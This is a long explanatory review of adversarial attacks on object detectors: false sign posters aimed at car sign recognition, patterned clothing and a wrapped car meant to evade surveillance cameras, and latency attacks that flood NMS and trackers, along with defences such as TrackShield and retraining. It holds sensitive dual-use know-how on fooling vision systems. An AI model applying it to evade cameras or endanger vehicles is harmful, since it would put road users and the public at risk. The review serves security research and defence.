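Posters that a detector mistakes for signs are a greater threat to systems that remember signs than attacks that hide real ones, because the car needs to store a false sign only once. When the formulas account for memory, SIB's transferred hiding attack succeeds 12.4% of the time, while its transferred false sign succeeds 64.2% of the time.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make 60-centimetre posters that detectors mistake for signs. They built the attack on YOLOv5. Outdoors, YOLOv3 mistook their stop-sign poster for a real sign in 94% of frames, YOLOv11 in 81% and YOLOv4 in 64%. The attack was less effective at night, when YOLOv5 made this error in 47.8% of frames.

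They then drove two commercial cars past their posters ten times in each set-up, clearing the cars' memory between runs. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or "children crossing" warning in 97% of passes. An observer in the back seat judged success from the cars' displays, so the result does not show whether the cars braked in response.

In a separate simulation, a car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs, while three earlier kinds of false sign never made it stop. Ma and colleagues attribute this to detection distance. The car recognised an earlier poster only when it was close, too late to affect its decision, but recognised the new one from much farther away.

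People can see the posters but have difficulty identifying them as an attack. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the image contained a real sign, and 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life.

A false detection does not always make a car stop either. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tested patterns carried by pedestrians, which combine into a false stop sign when the pedestrians walk close together. In several tests the detector often reported a stop sign, but the car did not stop. The study leaves the reason open.

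### What tracking, maps and other sensors absorb

Voting over several frames removes isolated errors with little overhead. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) combined voting with image filtering, a retrained model and a check for unusual outputs, and the attack success rate fell from 37.4% to 18.2%. Because this result is for all four measures together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from voting. Voting offers little protection against a pattern that produces the same error in most frames.

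An attack from which the car would soon recover can still succeed if it acts during braking. *RACF* (2026) ran a car-control loop with a YOLO stop-sign detector and overlaid a patch on the sign for 0.5 to 3 seconds at the critical moment. Covering 90% or more of the sign caused missed or late braking every time. This shows that a well-timed gap in detection can be enough, but it shows little about the effect of the pattern, since a blank sheet covering that much of the sign would also hide it. Wu and colleagues also tested printed patches outdoors and in a driving simulator when evaluating their defence.

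A map protects best against changes to permanent features. It can show that a traffic light exists, as in the Karlsruhe test, and a map that includes stop signs could do the same for them. But it cannot show a light's current colour, and it may not include a temporary speed limit.

Radar and LiDAR can detect a pedestrian or truck that a patch hides from the camera. But neither sensor can normally read traffic lights or signs, so they offer little help against the attacks with the strongest evidence so far. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri note in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that Tesla deliberately omits both sensors from its driving systems.

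Adding a sensor also helps less if the software relies mainly on the camera. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) tested two object detectors that combine camera and radar. Strong vertical blur on the front camera lowered the mAP of both by 25%, while removing 70% of the radar points lowered it by only about 3%. The models typically use the camera to propose objects and keep only the radar points that match, so radar adds little when the camera detects nothing.

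The 25% loss may understate the dependence on the camera. At their strongest settings, six of the seven kinds of blur in the study lowered one detector's score to about 0.27 and the other's to between 0.35 and 0.36. Because the researchers altered only the front camera's images, the remaining accuracy may come largely from the other cameras. The study tested blurs and lens distortions, so it does not show how a printed patch would perform.

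Software that detects objects separately with each sensor avoids this weakness. Autoware's default set-up, for instance, finds pedestrians from LiDAR without a camera detection first. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, cites a 2021 attack using objects designed to be invisible to both camera and LiDAR. Such an object requires more work than a flat poster because the attacker has to control its shape as well as its appearance.

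### How much risk reaches the road

Detector-level success rates are a poor estimate of the road risk from hiding attacks on signs. They include misses at distances where the detector would fail anyway, and a car may need only a short period of correct detections to respond. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, adds that oversimplified test systems can misrepresent how an attack would work in a complete vehicle. For example, it describes an attack meant to turn small errors about a parked car into large errors in its predicted path, but Apollo would not predict a path for that car.

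Most combinations never succeeded and two succeeded in every run, so the 6.67% result does not mean that every car has a 6.67% chance of missing a patched sign. A pattern that works against one car model could affect every car with the same detector and software. If 1,000 cars passed such a sign in a day and 50 were of the vulnerable model, about 50 could miss it without any further effort from the attacker.

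Such failures are worth preventing because many cars have sign recognition. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the systems sold in the United States in 2023. The figure is better read as an upper limit, because it counts all sales by five brands, while the researchers tested one model from each of four. Even so, those brands sold about 4.4 million vehicles that year.

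The consequences depend on who is driving and how the car uses the sign. If a driver-assistance system only displays signs, an attentive driver can still stop at one it misses. If a car brakes automatically for a false sign, the driver behind may have very little time to react.

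## Patterns that hide people and vehicles from surveillance cameras

People who wear adversarial patterns past surveillance cameras usually want to go undetected, whereas a pedestrian whom a car fails to detect is a victim of the attack. This makes the attack easier, because the wearer can find out where a fixed camera is, choose a route and keep the pattern facing the lens. In other ways the attack is harder than on the road, because many cameras look down from poles or walls, the people in view are small or partly hidden behind one another, and cloth folds as the wearer walks.

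Distance causes much of the difficulty. If a camera has a 90-degree field of view and software shrinks each frame to 640 pixels across, the frame covers a width of 3 metres at a distance of 1.5 metres, and a print 24 centimetres wide spans about 51 pixels. At 10 metres the frame covers 20 metres and the print spans about 8 pixels, which leaves little room for a detailed pattern.

A fixed camera also has many chances to detect each person. Suppose it analyses 10 frames per second, a person stays in view for 5 seconds, and a pattern hides that person in each frame with an independent probability of 90%. If a single detection sets off the alarm, the person has only a 0.5% chance of avoiding it. If the alarm needs three detections in a row, that chance rises to about 96%. Real errors tend to occur in consecutive frames, which would help the wearer under the single-detection rule and hurt under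 the three-detection rule. Requiring consecutive detections to reduce false alarms can therefore make a mediocre pattern effective.

### From a cardboard patch to printed clothing

In 2019, Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven made a printed patch that hid people from YOLOv2 and could be worn around the neck (World Economic Forum, 2019). The team hoped that a T-shirt print could make a person "virtually invisible for automatic surveillance cameras", according to a news report on techyes.

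Unlike a patch on cardboard, a patch on a shirt doesn't stay flat. Xu and colleagues modelled how fabric deforms and designed a print to work across those deformations. The print ran from the upper chest to just above the waist. According to Biometric Update, it hid its wearer from the detector 52% to 63% of the time in physical tests, depending on the training method.

A print on the chest doesn't work against a camera behind the wearer, so later designs cover more of the garment. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews work that uses 3D models of clothing to optimise its texture. The attacker can then average the loss over many camera directions and poses, much as attacks on road signs average over distances. noRecognition, a clothing project by the security specialist Bill Swearingen, mostly uses repeating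 tiles. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) explains that a tiled pattern survives when the fabric is cut and stays in view whichever part of the garment faces the camera.

These prints are conspicuous. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a T-shirt that looks plain black until a heating unit in the fabric brings out the pattern. The design targets infrared as well as visible-light detectors. Many surveillance cameras switch to infrared at night, when a pattern made of ordinary dyes may disappear.

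### Transfer between pedestrian detectors

A pedestrian seldom knows which detector a camera runs, so a useful pattern has to work on models it was not built for. Yan and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with a patch called TriPatch.

Its loss has three terms. The first lowers the confidence of candidates labelled as a person, and the second lowers their overlap with the real person. The third acts on the overlaps among the most confident candidates, to disturb non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS always keeps the highest-scoring box in a group, so suppression among these boxes, which Yan and colleagues suggest may occur, cannot by itself hide a person. The third term may instead help because lower confidence scores also reduce it. Removing any one of the three terms weakened the attack.

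The paper describes seven detectors but reports results for eight: seven YOLO models, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9, and Faster R-CNN. The test images came from COCO and from INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs. Yan and colleagues counted each detector's own output on unpatched images as correct, so every detector starts at an mAP of 100 however many people it misses. The scores are therefore not comparable with mAP figures in other studies. The table gives the scores for four of the detectors on patched images.

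| Detector attacked | INRIA, patch built on it | INRIA, patches built on others | COCO, patch built on it | COCO, patches built on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 6.19 | 4.99–10.86 | 3.55 | 1.19–9.70 |
| YOLOv8 | 7.42 | 12.35–20.67 | 2.78 | 4.82–14.87 |
| YOLOv9 | 6.95 | 14.83–25.68 | 2.52 | 6.15–16.25 |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.40 | 32.21–44.25 | 8.31 | 13.96–24.28 |

The paper's text places the attacked detectors in the columns of the results, but the labels place them in the rows. The ranges given here for patches built on other detectors follow the text. If the labels were right, a patch built on YOLOv2 would work better against six other detectors than against YOLOv2 itself, which seems unlikely, and the INRIA range for YOLOv9 would widen to 0.31–32.75. The paper also describes the attacks as generally more effective on INRIA than on COCO, but all eight same-model scores are lower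 on COCO.

On either reading, the patches transferred well, and no detector kept more than 44.25 of its 100 mAP points. *AdvSerial* found much weaker transfer from YOLO models to Faster R-CNN, though it counted successful cases instead of measuring mAP. Some of the drop in the new study may come from the patches covering part of the body, and the comparison does not include a blank patch to test this. Even UPC, the weakest of the older attacks, left the detectors with only 49 to 64 points on INRIA. The scores may also overstate the danger, as Cao and colleagues argued for cars, because a box around part of a person can still set off an intruder alarm.

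The old approach still works against newer YOLO versions. The 2019 method of Thys and colleagues, one of the comparisons, lowered YOLOv8's score on INRIA to 16.24 and YOLOv9's to 15.78.

The physical tests are much narrower than the digital ones. Volunteers wore a patch 24 centimetres square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it directly or turned 30 degrees to either side. The researchers ran 20 trials for each combination and report that the patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. They call 1.5 metres "far-range", but a camera on a pole is normally several metres from anyone it films. With only 20 trials per combination, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence) even if every trial succeeded. The tests support a claim about a person standing close to a camera, perhaps at a door or a shop counter, but give little evidence of how well the patch would work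 on a street.

### Decals seen from above

A drone camera looking straight down sees a vehicle from much farther away. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (September 2026) studied roof decals for this case in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They designed the decals from the start within three physical limits: the colours a particular printer can produce, the size of a flat panel on the vehicle, and the fine detail that a camera loses at altitude.

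They calculated the loss of detail as

ρ = Rg / s,

where R is the number of pattern points across the decal, s is the decal's width and g is the width of ground that one image pixel covers. With 256 points across 2 metres and 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, ρ is about 7. The camera therefore blends about 7 points into the width of each pixel, and the whole decal is only about 36 pixels wide in the image.

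Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find the printable ones. Restricting a decal to these colours, rather than allowing any colour, made the attack more successful on three of six segmentation models and less successful on two of four object detectors. The attackers had full access to one segmentation model and to RetinaNet, a one-stage detector. They used the other models to test whether the attack transferred.

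The decals had little effect on the detectors. After Shrestha and colleagues subtracted the success rate of a control decal of the same size, no detector showed a net success rate above 2.6%. Most of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object on the roof, and studies without such a control may be measuring the same effect.

In a physical test, the printed decals had no detectable effect. The test could only rule out success rates above 13.3%, and the rate in simulation was 12.1%, so it could not show whether the printed decals worked as well as the simulated ones or not at all. Earlier findings are mixed. Shrestha and colleagues cite Hartnett and colleagues, who judged attacks on overhead detectors much harder than previously considered attacks, and Woo and Lee, who found a large gap between digital and physical results. But Du and colleagues placed patches on and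 around real cars and reported that the attack carried over to the physical world.

### The wrapped Toyota

The best-known vehicle demonstration of 2026 involved a roadside camera from the American company Flock Safety. Its cameras record each vehicle's licence plate, make, model, colour and other identifying details. They operate in more than 5,000 communities across 49 states, according to Fortune (2026).

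In August, Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. "We proved it was effective," he said afterwards, as quoted in TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). Bitdefender wrote that the patterns defeat the software that identifies objects, logs plates and triggers alerts, but that a person watching the video would still see a car. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* cautioned that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

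The fuller account that followed was less impressive. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras*, from September, describes three stages:

| Condition of the car | What the camera did |
|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence |
| Body wrapped | Still detected it, at times as if the pattern had no effect |
| Body and windows wrapped | Did not trigger |

The pattern on the body was therefore not enough without covering the windows, which also blocked the driver's view and removed one of the features that make a car look like a car. A plain wrap over the same windows would show whether the pattern contributed anything, but Carscoops mentions no such control. It also doesn't give the number of passes or how often the camera misses ordinary cars. Without that miss rate, a single miss is weak evidence, because these cameras make plenty of mistakes unaided. Jalopnik's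 *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) mentions that Roseville, California, reported correct plate readings only 29% of the time, although reading a plate is a different task from detecting a vehicle.

It is also unclear what a missed detection would mean for the driver. Swearingen says a Flock camera saves a photograph only if it detects a vehicle with at least 75% confidence. If so, the camera saved no photograph of the wrapped Yaris. But according to the August report, the camera recorded the car and failed to classify it, in which case an officer could still find the car by watching the footage. CEHRP (2022) took apart an older camera and found that a motion sensor triggered it, so it would probably photograph anything that moved past, including people and bicycles. Neither Carscoops article included a response from Flock.

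### Which models Swearingen tested

The headlines also drew on a claim that the patterns beat 11 detection algorithms. TechSpot linked the algorithms to Flock's plate readers, Axon's police body cameras and the facial recognition company Clearview AI. *DarkCogswell* (2026), hamradio.my's summary of Swearingen's published research, lists five models that detect people, four that detect faces and two that recognise faces. It lists none as a vehicle detector, so the tests provide little evidence about the wrapped car.

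Swearingen describes a narrower result than the headlines do. "I have beat every model I have tested," he told Fast Company Middle East, but he said he was still searching for one pattern that works across many models at once. Beating 11 models with different patterns would not protect someone who wears a single shirt. The project's roughly 31 million tests were digital.

In a simulation summarized by hamradio.my, clothing that covered the whole body escaped detection in 148 of 240 trials (61.7%) against a YOLOv5 person detector that Swearingen extracted from a commercial surveillance camera. The pattern was designed without images of the people in these trials. The rate was 90% against the standard small YOLOv5. The summary also describes a sensible control, a solid black garment of the same shape, but does not report how often that garment escaped detection in these trials. A 61.7% rate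 would not keep a person hidden for long. If five cameras each made one independent attempt to detect the wearer, the chance that all five would miss is about 9%.

Flock's detector is probably a YOLO model, at least on some cameras, but the evidence is secondhand. In *The Camouflage Hoodie*, rawveg (2026) writes that Swearingen took apart a model file from Flock cameras and that the file had "yoloV5" in its name. This fits the research summary, which mentions an extracted YOLOv5 but does not name the camera's maker. The file name does not show whether Flock had retrained or modified the model, which cameras run it, or whether the same file detected the Yaris. A statement from Flock or an independent examination of a current camera would settle what detector Flock uses.

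### Evasion as a threat and as protection

A printed pattern that hides a burglar from a detector can also hide a protester. Yan and colleagues present their patch as a threat to public security, while Long and colleagues present their shirt as a way to preserve privacy, though both are meant to make a detector miss a person.

An intruder whom the detector misses sets off no alarm. In 2019, an official told Biometric Update that terrorists or a hostile state would "very likely" exploit a technique of this kind in an attack, but physical tests since then have mostly involved willing volunteers at short range. Average results also don't reflect some of an intruder's advantages. Someone who plans to pass a particular camera can learn its position, perhaps identify its model, and practise in private on a similar one.

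The privacy argument rests on documented misuse. Fortune reports that Florida police officer Christopher Goodson made more than 700 unauthorised Flock searches for his estranged wife's vehicle between September 2024 and June 2026. Police can also use Flock cameras to track people. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of police searches for people by description, some of which mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Drivers and pedestrians cannot opt out of this tracking. Swearingen says he was partly motivated by his unease about cameras tracking participants at a protest last year. Simon Weckert told 404 Media that he made a camouflage shirt in response to Berlin's first police-run object recognition cameras.

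Both arguments assume that the patterns work, but everyday privacy would require them to be far more reliable than a single break-in would. Swearingen told the DEF CON audience on a slide that more than 100 cameras had logged their faces that day. Even if a garment had an independent 99% chance of defeating each of 100 cameras, the wearer would have only a 37% chance of passing all of them unnoticed. An intruder who had to pass only one camera would succeed 99% of the time. On present evidence, these patterns are more useful to a prepared intruder than to someone who wants to walk through a city without leaving a record.

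A pattern that fails can also leave the wearer worse off. Police already search for people by their clothes, and a dense geometric print is easier to describe and find than a grey coat. The wrapped Yaris is also conspicuous to human observers. A system can look for faces separately, so hiding the body does not necessarily hide the face. Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, an interview with Swearingen, treats person detection and facial recognition as different problems, but advertising for such clothing may blur the distinction.

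Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) calls the idea cool but raises the concern that it is "mostly security theater", and argues that there is no reason to trust such products without serious testing. Commercial interest makes independent tests more important. Swearingen's crowdfunding campaign had raised $194,103 by 4 September, according to rawveg, against a goal of $5,000. He keeps the strongest patterns off his website so that camera operators cannot train their models on them. This may keep the patterns useful for longer, but it also stops outside researchers from checking them. An expert quoted by Schneier on Security defends the clothes as a visible sign of resistance, which does not require them to fool any camera.

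Detection failures are also a poor remedy for the abuse that Fortune describes, because Goodson used his department's own access to Flock. Limiting who may search and regularly checking the search logs could have stopped him much earlier and would have protected every driver, with or without a wrap. But police departments and Flock control those measures, and the people under surveillance cannot impose them.

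## Attacks that slow the detector down

An attacker can also cause harm by making a correct list of objects arrive late. Suppose a camera delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds and an attack raises the processing time to 50 milliseconds per frame. If the software processes every frame in order, it finishes 60 frames in the first three seconds while the camera delivers 90. The newest output then describes the road as it was a second earlier. Software that skips the waiting frames stays more up to date, but it checks the road only 20 times a second instead of 30.

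Mean average precision (mAP) does not measure when a detection arrives, so it does not reflect delays caused by latency attacks. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns that a monitor based only on accuracy may not flag these attacks.

### How false boxes multiply the work

The network pass takes about the same time for every image of a given size. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) takes longer when more candidate boxes score above the confidence threshold, because each round compares the best remaining box with all the others.

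Non-maximum suppression finishes quickly on an ordinary image because most boxes are duplicates. If 100 boxes closely cover the same pedestrian, the first round deletes 99 of them after 99 comparisons. If no two boxes overlap enough for a deletion, the algorithm has to compare every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n boxes.

| Boxes above the threshold | Comparisons if all cover one object | Comparisons if NMS deletes none |
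|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 4,950 |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 49,995,000 |

With 100 times as many separate boxes, NMS needs about 10,000 times as many comparisons. An attacker therefore wants many small boxes spread across the image, each scoring just above the threshold.

The delay grows less steeply than the number of comparisons, because a graphics processor makes many of them at once. *Underload* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models the time as constant up to a certain number of boxes, then growing with the square of that number. The extra time went mainly into computation on two small Jetson computers, but on desktop graphics processors it went mainly into moving data to and from the main processor. A faster graphics chip alone therefore does not remove the problem.

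The model's design also limits how many boxes an attack can create. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, YOLOv5 can pass at most about 25,000 candidates to NMS and YOLOv8 about 8,000. In the worst case, NMS therefore makes about 312 million comparisons for YOLOv5 and 32 million for YOLOv8.

Whether the extra work matters depends on how much time the system has to spare. If an attack multiplies the duration of one stage by A, and the stages run one after another, the system misses its deadline only if

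A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f,

where T is the normal total time, D is the deadline and f is the attacked stage's normal share of T. In TIER IV's timings for a small YOLOX model, a frame took about 17 milliseconds, of which the final steps, including NMS, took about 1. With a deadline of 33 milliseconds, those steps would have to take more than 17 times as long before the frame was late. A computer that also runs other models would have less time to spare.

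### Daedalus, Phantom Sponges and Overload

Daedalus was the first of these attacks on NMS. It fills the output with false detections and shrinks their boxes so that NMS cannot remove them as duplicates. The attack was also demonstrated with printed posters. It was designed to lower accuracy, and the extra load on NMS was a side effect, but later attacks were designed to create that load.

*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira et al., 2023) presents a single universal perturbation designed to slow the detector on any frame. It adds "phantom" objects and tries to preserve the real detections, so that the attack goes unnoticed for longer. These aims conflict. When Wang and colleagues ran a weak version against a small YOLOv5 model, mAP@50 on Pascal VOC stayed at 72.1, close to the clean score of 73.3, but such a weak perturbation creates few false boxes. At the strongest setting, mAP@50 fell to 7.5. Part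 of that fall may come from false boxes that outrank real detections, because such boxes lower mAP even if the detector still finds every object.

*Overload* (2023) criticised both earlier methods as computationally intensive because they need gradients for the overlap between every pair of boxes. Its attack instead raises the confidence of as many boxes as possible, using a grid to target particular tiles of the image. A supplement to the published version, *Overload* (2024), found that a grid of about 5 × 5 worked best. The attack reportedly made YOLOv5 take up to ten times as long to process a single image on a Jetson NX.

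A later attack, Groundswell, increased the number of boxes far more than the processing time. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, its most aggressive setting raised the number of boxes entering NMS 188-fold, from 101 to about 19,000, but the total time per frame on a desktop graphics processor rose only 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The detector then found only 18% of the objects it had originally detected. A stealthier setting preserved 64% of them, but each frame took only 24.0 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a camera at 30 frames per second.

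### A sceptical test of the attacks

*Latency NMS Attacks: Is It Real Life or Is It Just Fantasy?* (Monteuuis et al., 2025) tested whether such delays would occur in deployed systems. Its evaluation framework, EVADE, covered four attacks with public code: Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, an improved version of Phantom Sponges, and Overload. The tests used 7 hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models, 3 export formats and 3 image collections. They also covered INT8 quantisation, which stores a model's numbers as 8-bit integers to make it run faster on small devices.

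Researchers who tested these attacks could not reproduce the claimed delays, and concluded that in their current form the attacks are "just fantasy". The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions, or even between sizes of the same version, so an attacker would need to know the exact model. The universal perturbations stopped working on a different dataset, even when both datasets showed road scenes. The attacks still worked after the model was converted to other export formats, and Overload also worked after INT8 quantisation. An attacker who has the right model may therefore not need to know how the manufacturer exported it.

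The evidence on hardware is less direct because Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes rather than timing every attack on every platform. They compared the results with the delays that different applications could tolerate, which ranged from 100 to 500 milliseconds. On a GPU, no YOLO model could produce enough boxes to exceed those limits. On a CPU, attacks on YOLOv5 could push NMS to 2 seconds, but attacks on YOLOv8 stayed below 500 milliseconds because YOLOv8 produces fewer candidate boxes.

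This conclusion depends heavily on the time limit. Wang and colleagues measured 13 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX under attack. That is about 77 milliseconds per frame, which meets a 100-millisecond limit but is more than twice the 33 milliseconds allowed at 30 frames per second. The two results are compatible, and a manufacturer has to decide which limit applies to its product. A people counter at a shop entrance could easily tolerate 77 milliseconds, but a car's emergency braking might not.

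EVADE also leaves out DetStorm, which has some of the most alarming physical results. DetStorm projects patterns into the scene and reportedly caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. Its code was not public, so Monteuuis and colleagues could only argue that it shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges. Their study is still the best evidence on the four attacks they tested, because they tested them under many more conditions than the original papers did.

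### What detectors without NMS remove

A detector without NMS has no step that takes longer as the number of boxes grows. YOLOv10 and the one-to-one head of YOLO26 score the same number of candidates in every frame and select the best without comparing their positions. RT-DETR, a real-time transformer detector, always produces 300 predictions. Wang and colleagues tested DETR and RT-DETR on grids of up to 100 copies of an object and found that processing time hardly changed.

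This protection depends on how the product is set up, because YOLO26 can also run with its other head, which needs NMS.

The tracker that receives the detections can still become overloaded. It compares each new detection with each track, the record it keeps of an object across frames. Increasing both tracks and detections from 20 to 200 raises the number of pairs from 400 to 40,000. The tracker usually keeps a track for several frames after its object disappears, so false objects in one frame add work in the next.

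Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues built an attack for this case in *TrackFlood* (September 2026). One part of its objective raises the number of detections above the threshold, and the other spreads them across the image, because four false boxes in nearly the same place may become one track, while four far apart become four tracks. With full access to each detector, they computed one universal perturbation for it and added this to unseen driving images from KITTI. They measured all delays on a Jetson AGX Orin.

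The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal. The table shows the median total time for detection and tracking as a multiple of normal, then the share of frames that took longer than 33 milliseconds. ByteTrack and OC-SORT are common trackers.

| Detector | Tracker | Budget of 8/255 | Budget of 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10n | ByteTrack | 1.47×, 0% late | 6.90×, 62% late |
| YOLOv10n | OC-SORT | 2.11×, 0% late | 13.54×, 100% late |
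| YOLO26n | ByteTrack | 1.18×, 0% late | 3.10×, 0% late |
| YOLO26n | OC-SORT | 1.37×, 0% late | 5.09×, 72% late |
| RT-DETR-l | ByteTrack | 1.09×, 0% late | 1.90×, 26% late |
| RT-DETR-l | OC-SORT | 1.11×, 0% late | 2.19×, 78% late |

At the smaller budget, where the perturbation is hard to see, the attack caused no late frames with these trackers. The nano YOLO models are so fast that even with the 1.47-fold slowdown, 99% of frames took about 10 milliseconds or less. The severe results required a budget of 32, which allows the attack to change each pixel value by up to an eighth of its range.

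BoT-SORT can correct for camera movement, but this takes a long time regardless of what the detector reports and leaves less time to spare on each frame. With this correction on and YOLOv10n as the detector, 7% of frames were late at a budget of 4 and 12% at a budget of 8. The attack added little time, but some frames were already close to the limit.

TrackFlood requires control of the digital image, and Gu and colleagues did not test a printed or projected version. They also ran the detector and tracker one after the other. Many real systems run the two at the same time on different frames, so slowing the tracker might not slow the whole system until the tracker takes longer than the detector.

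### Keeping the tracker on time

An older attack, SlowTrack, overloads the tracker that runs after an NMS-based detector. In a driving simulator, it reportedly caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. It works even when the detector is limited to 500 objects per frame, because the tracker accumulates false objects over many frames. If a tracker keeps unmatched tracks for 30 frames, 500 new false objects per frame could in principle build up to about 15,000 tracks.

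In October 2026, much the same team as for TrackFlood published a defence. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, combined three measures inside the tracker:

- A fixed cap limits how many tracks and detections enter each round of matching. It is always on, and in the main test it allowed at most 564 pairs per frame.
- A limit of 15 new tracks per frame applies when the tracker's workload looks abnormal.
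- If the abnormal workload persists, the software deletes tracks that are new, rarely matched or low in confidence.

They tested it with a small YOLOX model and ByteTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, using a video of pedestrians. This pipeline was too slow for a 33-millisecond deadline even without an attack, so they counted frames that took longer than 50 milliseconds.

| Condition | Average number of tracks | Average tracking time | Total time, slowest 1% of frames | Late frames |
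|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 41.4 ms or more | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 190.9 ms or more | 100% |
| Attack, new-track limit and deletion only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 94.6 ms or more | 100% |
| Attack, fixed caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 58.4 ms or more | 79.6% |
| Attack, full defence | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 48.8 ms or more | 0.7% |

The defence restored the speed partly because the tracker lost nearly all the real people. It averaged 1.8 tracks, while the same video normally produces about 20. The tracks were lost because the deletion rule removes any track that meets two of its three conditions, and every new track meets two by being new and rarely matched. A pedestrian who walks into view while the rule is active therefore gets no lasting track. In a separate replay, the rule was active in 341 of 400 attacked frames and deleted all 1,361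 tracks that began in them.

The same problem occurred on one video where the attack largely failed. The attack raised the average number of tracks only from 41.5 to 50.2 and barely affected speed, yet the defence cut the number to 4. Having no defence would have been better in that case. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that TrackShield keeps the tracker responsive but does not restore its accuracy. Giving a planner an almost empty list on time may be more dangerous than giving it data flagged as late, so the software should also report that the defence has switched on.

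On ordinary video, TrackShield reduced tracking accuracy slightly. MOTA, a score that penalises missed objects, false objects and swapped identities, fell by 1.06 points, from 57.57 to 56.51. This result favours the defence somewhat, because the researchers set the caps using clean frames from the same video. The attack was also unusually strong, with 220 calculation steps per pair of frames and no limit on how much the image could change. The researchers did not test an attacker who designs the perturbation around TrackShield.

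The caps also don't reduce the work done before matching. Some trackers run a second network on every detection to recognise a person's appearance. In their survey, Gu and colleagues note a test in which one such tracker took 10.94 seconds under attack and spent 10.85 of them on this second network, before the caps applied.

### Training a detector to produce fewer false boxes

Retraining can deal with the flood earlier, by teaching the detector not to report the false objects. Wang and colleagues tied this training to the hardware. They first measured how quickly a device compares boxes and moves data, then calculated how many boxes NMS can process before the deadline. The number of boxes C has to satisfy

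αC²/S + βC/B < T − T₀,

where S is the speed of the comparisons, B is the speed of data transfer, T is the time allowed per frame and T₀ is the time the network needs. The constants α and β come from measurements. The formula they print for the largest permitted C has a sign error, because it would allow fewer boxes when more time is available, but the inequality itself is sound.

*Can't Slow Me Down* (Wang et al., 2025) trains the detector on attacked images, with the attack aimed at the objectness loss. Wang and colleagues found that false objects are easier to create in the background than on top of real objects, so they concentrated the training attack on the background. They adjusted the attacked area until the number of false boxes fell within the device's limit.

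Under attack, the retrained detector ran at 43 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX, up from 13. This cut the time per frame from about 77 milliseconds to 23, back under the 33-millisecond limit. The loss in clean accuracy varied greatly between datasets. The table gives mAP@50 before and after retraining. BDD is the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset of road scenes. The last column gives the share of lost accuracy that retraining recovered under Overload.

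| Model | Images | Clean, before → after | Under Overload, before → after | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | VOC | 73.3 → 68.9 | 4.5 → 53.3 | 71% |
| YOLOv5s | COCO | 51.3 → 43.6 | 7.9 → 36.7 | 66% |
| YOLOv5s | BDD | 50.7 → 34.6 | 4.7 → 26.5 | 47% |
| YOLOv8s | VOC | 82.5 → 72.6 | 7.7 → 66.5 | 79% |
| YOLOv8s | COCO | 57.7 → 45.7 | 20.1 → 42.0 | 58% |
| YOLOv8s | BDD | 53.4 → 39.3 | 5.7 → 36.0 | 64% |

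Wang and colleagues highlight that YOLOv5s lost only 4.4 points on VOC, but the same model lost 16.1 points on road scenes, nearly a third of its clean accuracy. They suggest that small, distant vehicles and pedestrians leave more background for an attack to use. The speed measurements used VOC, where YOLOv5s lost the least accuracy. A car may never encounter this attack, so protection against it would not justify losing nearly a third of the detector's accuracy on every ordinary drive. Two older training methods did no better on clean road scenes, with YOLOv5s scoring 34.0 and 33.8.

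### Caps on the number of boxes

Limiting the number of boxes is much simpler than retraining, but the effect depends on where the software applies the limit. The NMS function in the Ultralytics software applies one limit before it compares boxes and another afterward. The first allows up to 30,000 boxes, more than YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 can produce, so it never takes effect. The second keeps at most 300 detections by default, but it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons because NMS has already made them.

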